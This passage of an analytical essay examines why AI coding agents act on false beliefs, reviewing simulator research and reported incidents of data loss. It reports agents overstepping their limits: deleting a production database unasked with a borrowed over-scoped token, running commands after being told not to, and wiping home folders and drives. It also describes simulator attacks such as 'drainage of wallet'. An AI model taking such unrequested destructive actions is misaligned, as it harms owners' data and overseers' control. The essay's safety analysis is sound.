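When an action fails, the agent may attribute the failure to something other than the false belief that caused it. In Song and Cai's example of the closed door, the agent can still believe the door is open after failing to walk through it. The agent can't tell from the message "You can't go that way" which of its assumptions was wrong.

Song and Cai designed HYBRID-WM to catch false states before the agent acts on them. It works on tasks that consist of linked items, each with a status such as pending, completed or failed. A small model, trained on real transitions from the same environment, predicts what each action would change. The language model sees these predictions, chooses an action, and writes down what it expects to change. A program then compares the two forecasts. If $A$ is the set of items the language model expects to change and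 $B$ is the set the small model expects to change, their agreement is

$$C = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In one of the paper's examples, the agent is about to carry out task 3 and predicts that this will also complete task 7. The small model predicts that only task 3 will change, so $C$ is 1/2. The program then prompts the language model to revise its answer, with the explanation that task 7 still depends on task 4, which is pending.

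If the check detects a share $\alpha$ of the false predictions and the agent corrects a share $\beta$ of those, the error rate falls from $e$ to

$$e\,(1 - \alpha\beta)$$

This assumes that the check never leads the agent to reject a correct prediction. The check also can't detect an error that both models make, because their predictions would agree. And it needs a model trained on the agent's environment, which an agent on an unfamiliar machine would not have.

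The paper's main result is that HYBRID-WM raised task success to 83.8%, from 66.8% for an ordinary agent. In most of these runs, a program took the place of the language model and drew choices, false predictions and corrections from set probabilities. Song and Cai calibrated these probabilities on five real episodes with GPT-4o-mini, all from one of their four sets of tasks, and adjusted them for the other three. The gain shows what would happen if those probabilities were right, so it is weak evidence about real agents.

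In a live test with GPT-4o-mini, 17.6% of the statuses the model predicted were false without the checks, compared with 3.5% with them. But both versions completed every task in all four sets, so the false predictions did not affect success. In another live test, where the agent had to follow links between facts in a database, 88.8% of the ordinary agent's predicted statuses were false, yet it succeeded 83.3% of the time. HYBRID-WM reduced the false statuses to 79.7% and raised success to 87.2%.

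An agent can be wrong so often and still succeed because the program gives it the true state of every item before each choice. A false prediction therefore lasts only until the next step. In the door example, the agent assumes the door has opened and gets no such update, so these live runs do not test that situation.

The best evidence on lasting false states is still the AppWorld experiment by Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, in which false reports of success made agents complete fewer tasks. These reports stayed in the history, and nothing corrected them automatically. But the researchers planted them, so the experiment does not show whether agents treat their own predictions the same way.

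### Do source labels change an agent's choice?

None of these studies tested whether labeling a prediction as a prediction makes an agent more careful with it. Chen and Chen put true and imagined outcomes under the same heading, "Lookahead note", so their results show how models respond to a note's content, but not whether putting "predicted" or "observed" in the heading would change the response.

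In their experiments, Qian and colleagues warned every agent with access to the simulator that the simulator's output was "predictive, not authoritative", so the effect of the warning is unknown. Song and Cai likewise always told the agent that the small model's forecasts were predictions. The pseudocode in Qian and colleagues' January 2026 preprint includes a source label that the version published in July omits.

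The case for source labels therefore still rests on argument alone. An agent could read the label and still treat the prediction as fact.

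## What recorded losses of files and money show

Agents have deleted live files, a company's database and whole home folders that their owners wanted to keep. It is less clear what we can learn about simulators from these losses, because Imgrund and colleagues knew of no publicly available agent that relied on a separate simulator when they wrote *False Prophets*, published in November 2026. Some research systems, such as TomasuLLM, do use one.

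*False Prophets* reports in its abstract that attackers can cause mispredictions up to 95% of the time. That figure matches Qwen-AgentWorld's result in its worst category, scripts that depend on outside facts, where it got 5% of outputs exactly right. The 95% figure counts wrong outputs in a test, not agents that did damage. The researchers also chose not to publish a complete attack on an agent.

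As far as the accounts show, none of these agents used a simulator to make a prediction. The recorded losses are therefore relevant to a wider failure, in which an agent acts on an unchecked belief about a system. These agents resemble the one that assumed a door was open and planned its walk through the next room.

### The test copy that led to live files

In September 2026, a developer asked Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical data on stock options. The agent was told to make and test its changes on copies and leave the originals alone. The Ukrainian article *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something"; InternetUA, 2026) describes the incident in detail. The first ten of eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment called the "mirror".

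The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location on the computer. Opening one gives access to the files at that location, in this case the developer's live files. While clearing out the mirror, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted and 48,218 belonged to the live project. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, the agent had written the faulty clean-up script itself.

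The deletion also damaged the project's Git repository, which should have held earlier versions. Git could still list thousands of file names because its index survived, but the stored contents were gone. Anyone who checked only the list might have thought the files were safe. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable and reports that other developers criticised the lack of a remote backup.

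A read-only query would have exposed the mistake. The Windows command `dir /AL /S` lists the links in a folder and its subfolders, including junctions. A dry run that followed the junctions, as the script did, could also have exposed it, because it would have listed more than seven times as many files as the agent was supposed to delete.

The developer had sensibly asked the agent to work on a copy, but the mirror contained junctions that led back to the originals. The instruction to leave the originals alone did not protect them because the agent did not realise it was deleting them. Unlike most agents in Zhong and colleagues' collection of incidents, it reported the damage promptly, but the files were already gone.

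### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software for car-rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes how an agent deleted the company's production database in April 2026. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found mismatched login credentials.

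The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a single request that deleted the volume in nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments shared the volume's ID. But the volume held the production data. Looking up where the volume was in use would have tested the guess without changing anything.

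The agent used a token that Crane had created to add and remove web domains. He did not know that it could also delete volumes. He writes that every Railway token has full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that users could already limit a token to one project or environment. He concedes that Railway did not make this option obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

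Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so users could undo them, but a request sent directly to its programming interface took effect immediately. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive responded to the news by saying that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to those requests.

Crane believed that the backups had been deleted along with the volume and that the newest usable copy was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to pick up cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

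Railway then recovered the database. Abdelwahab says the customer got all its data back, and *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) dates the recovery to two days after the deletion. Abdelwahab also says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane was therefore also mistaken about the state of the system, though his mistake came from what he could see on Railway's service and not from an agent's guess.

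### The law professor's notes

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 4 November 2026 Claude deleted files belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had asked it to renumber pages. He lost his syllabus for the autumn term and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law, but recovered both from Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

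The reports do not establish what the agent believed. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* quotes the agent's apology for deleting the files "through my own carelessness", but the apology does not identify any mistaken belief. The agent might have taken the originals for spare copies, or known what they were and written a faulty command.

The case is good evidence for keeping file versions where an agent can't change or delete them, but it is weak evidence about unchecked beliefs. Saving the renumbered documents under new names and opening them before deleting anything would have guarded against either mistake.

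### Deletions that resemble the clean-up command

Imgrund and colleagues' clean-up command is hypothetical, but real commands have gone wrong in similar ways. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* gives one that Claude wrote and ran during routine maintenance:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three names in the command are project folders. A Unix shell replaces the last with the path of the user's home folder, so the command deleted the home folder as well. The developer lost documents, family photos and years of project files. The command also deleted the computer's stored passwords, so Claude Code could no longer connect to its own service. Putting `echo` in front of the command would have printed the full path of the home folder. Docker sells tools for isolating programs, so it has an interest in such stories, but the danger is clear from the command itself.

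Two reports from August 2026 also concern home folders. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* says the agent mistook the home folder for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error. Reading the path and listing a few files would probably have shown that the folder was not a backup.

The other report, Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, is closer to the clean-up command. It gives the cause as a "variable collision", which usually means that two pieces of code use the same variable name, so one can change a value the other depends on. The delete command can then be valid and still have the wrong target. Printing the variable just before the deletion would normally reveal the wrong target.

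Some failures come from how a command is written, not from the state of the machine. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI-generated script wipes developer's hard drive* (2026) describes a script that OpenAI's Codex wrote to remove folders of cached Python files. The script instead emptied the user's F: drive, including project files. According to the user's Reddit post, the script put a backslash before quotation marks, which some command-line programs accept, but it passed the command from PowerShell to an older Windows shell that handles backslashes differently.

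The agent's implicit prediction of how a program would read the command was wrong. Printing the command might not have revealed the error, because the text would still have contained the intended path. Running it in a disposable copy of the system would have been a better test.

Other cases are harder to classify. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, includes accounts from two users. One lost about 240 GB from a downloads folder and other places after asking Codex to move some source code to the D: drive. The user had redirected several personal folders to that drive, so Codex may have confused two locations, as Claude Code did with the junctions.

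The other owner asked Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project. According to that account, Codex began deleting the whole C: drive, and about 700 GB was lost. The first sign of trouble was "permission denied" errors. Permissions had protected some files, but not the owner's own data.

### How a lost record can become a wrong payment

The PocketOS deletion shows how data loss can cause money problems. After the company restored a three-month-old backup, its newest customers no longer had accounts in the database, but Stripe, its payment service, was still charging them. Before Railway recovered the missing data, Crane expected the mismatch to take weeks to clear up.

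An agent working from the restored database in the meantime could have read the records accurately and still concluded that these customers were paying for nothing. It might then have refunded their payments or cancelled their subscriptions. The backup's date would have shown that recent customers were missing, and Stripe's records would have confirmed this.

Railway could restore the database because it had another copy of the data, but a copy of a payment record does not bring back the money from a mistaken refund. Successful file recoveries are therefore no guide to how much of a mistaken payment an owner could get back.

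A separate simulator could also run up charges for its operator without making any payments. In an attack called "drainage of wallet", described by Imgrund and colleagues, the attacker gives the agent a short script that prints an enormous amount of text. The operator pays for every token the simulator generates in trying to reproduce that text, then pays again for the agent to read the result. Imgrund and colleagues infer this risk from how simulators behave, not from an actual loss.

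### Sorting the losses by cause

Most of these losses needed several things to go wrong. The table separates four of them for the cases with enough detail.

| Loss | False belief about the system | More access than the task needed | No backup beyond the agent's reach | What the owner had asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,218 live files | Yes, it took junctions for folders | Yes, it could delete the originals | Yes, none reported | Changes to copies only |
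| PocketOS database | Yes, by the agent's account | Yes, the token covered the whole account | No, Railway had a copy | A routine task in staging |
| Law professor's notes | Unknown | Probably | No, Dropbox had earlier versions | Renumbered pages |
| Home folder taken for a backup | Yes, reportedly | Probably | Unknown | A routine backup |
| Home folder in a delete command | Unknown | Yes, it could delete personal files | Unknown | Routine maintenance |
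| Contents of the F: drive | Yes, about how a shell reads quotation marks | Probably | Unknown | Removal of cache folders |

In every row the agent did something its owner had not asked for, without necessarily ignoring an instruction. The agent that followed the junctions apparently didn't realise it was breaking the rule about originals, and better information could have prevented the mistake.

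The PocketOS case is less clear. In its explanation, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user requests them. Deleting a volume is not a Git command, so that rule did not strictly apply. But the agent also quoted a rule against guessing, and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

Crane mentions a clearer example from December 2025. A Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed the incident to a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode. A more accurate prediction would not have helped, because the agent was not supposed to act.

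The people involved also disagree about which cause matters most. In TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane puts more weight on Railway's permissions and backups than on the model's decision. Abdelwahab accepts that Railway had to change its product but emphasises that the agent went outside its task. Both have a stake in the answer, since Crane lost data that Abdelwahab's company hosted. The Tom's Hardware article *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted that Cursor and Anthropic had made no comparable statements by the time Railway restored the data.

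It may be impossible to settle on a single cause. Crane would probably have kept his database, or recovered it at once, if the agent had looked up the volume, if the token had covered only web domains, or if the deletion had been delayed by 48 hours.

### Which cases support which view

The delete command that included the home folder supports simulating first, because the mistake is visible in the command and a simulator that understands Unix should predict it without knowing anything about the machine. The same may be true of the backslash, although that depends on a detail of how two Windows shells interact. The junctions are a poor case for simulation because, unless the history showed that the folders were links, a simulator would probably have predicted that the script would empty only the mirror.

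PocketOS is the best example for those who want agents to attach uncertainty to their predictions. If the agent's explanation is right, the deletion depended on its assumption that only staging would be affected. A note that nobody had checked this assumption could have made the agent or its owner stop. But an agent can't flag an assumption it doesn't notice. None of the accounts includes a confidence level from before the deletion, so we can't tell how well calibrated the agent was.

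Grounding has stronger support, because quick, harmless queries could have exposed the junctions, the location of the PocketOS volume and the true contents of the supposed backup. These checks are easy to name in hindsight, now that the false beliefs are known. An agent about to clear a folder could check hundreds of facts about it, so its developer would have had to decide beforehand that it should always check links, paths and the destination of every delete request. That list seems reasonable for deletions.

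Every case fits the fourth view, that the priority is to limit what a wrong action can destroy. Baude and Crane got their data back because another company held copies that the agent had not destroyed. The copies worked even though nobody knows what went wrong in Baude's case. The developer with the junctions had relied on a Git history that the agent could delete.

However, any report of lost data lends some support to limiting damage, since a good backup would have saved the data whatever caused the deletion. We can't tell from such reports whether limiting damage is more worthwhile than preventing mistakes, because they leave out the burden of backups, delays and restrictions in all the sessions where nothing went wrong.

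### How far the reports can be trusted

InternetUA and SC Media UK both cite TechRadar's coverage of the 48,000 files, and TechRadar relied on a Reddit post that is no longer online. The three articles give the same numbers because they repeat one account, so their agreement does not confirm it. The PocketOS case is better documented, because the customer and the provider both published the delete request and agree that the agent sent it.

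Early accounts can also overstate the loss. Crane wrote his post before Railway recovered the data, so someone who read only that post would have thought three months of records were gone. Secondhand reports add other errors. Mallett, for instance, describes Cursor as an Anthropic product, but it is another company's tool that was running Anthropic's model.

The agents' explanations are even weaker evidence. A language model writes its explanation afterward, from a history that now includes the damage and often an angry question. In Crane's case, the history also contained rules about guessing and destructive commands, so a confession to breaking them was a natural response. The model could have written much the same text even if an assumption about staging had not led to the deletion.

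The agent that wiped a home folder in August reportedly replied "Sorry, typo", but a typing error is a different cause from mistaking the folder for a backup. One may have led to the other, and the reply is too short to tell. A log of the agent's commands would be more useful because it could show whether the agent had looked up the path or the volume before deleting the folder, though not what it would have concluded from the result.

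The cases are also self-selected. A deleted database makes news, while an agent that lists a folder, notices a link and stops does not. Owners may keep quiet about embarrassing losses, and some may never notice a missing file. Most of the cases here involve Claude or Codex, but both are widely used, so they are not necessarily more dangerous than other agents.

Above all, nobody has counted the safe runs. If the public knows of $k$ losses, owners report a share $r$ of all losses, and agents have completed $N$ comparable runs, the rate of loss per run is

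$$\frac{k}{rN}$$

Suppose $k$, the number of reported losses, is 10. If owners report half of all losses and there have been a billion runs, agents cause a loss once in 50 million runs. If owners report 1% of losses and there have been ten million runs, the rate is one in 10,000. Ten reports are compatible with both rates, which differ by a factor of 5,000.
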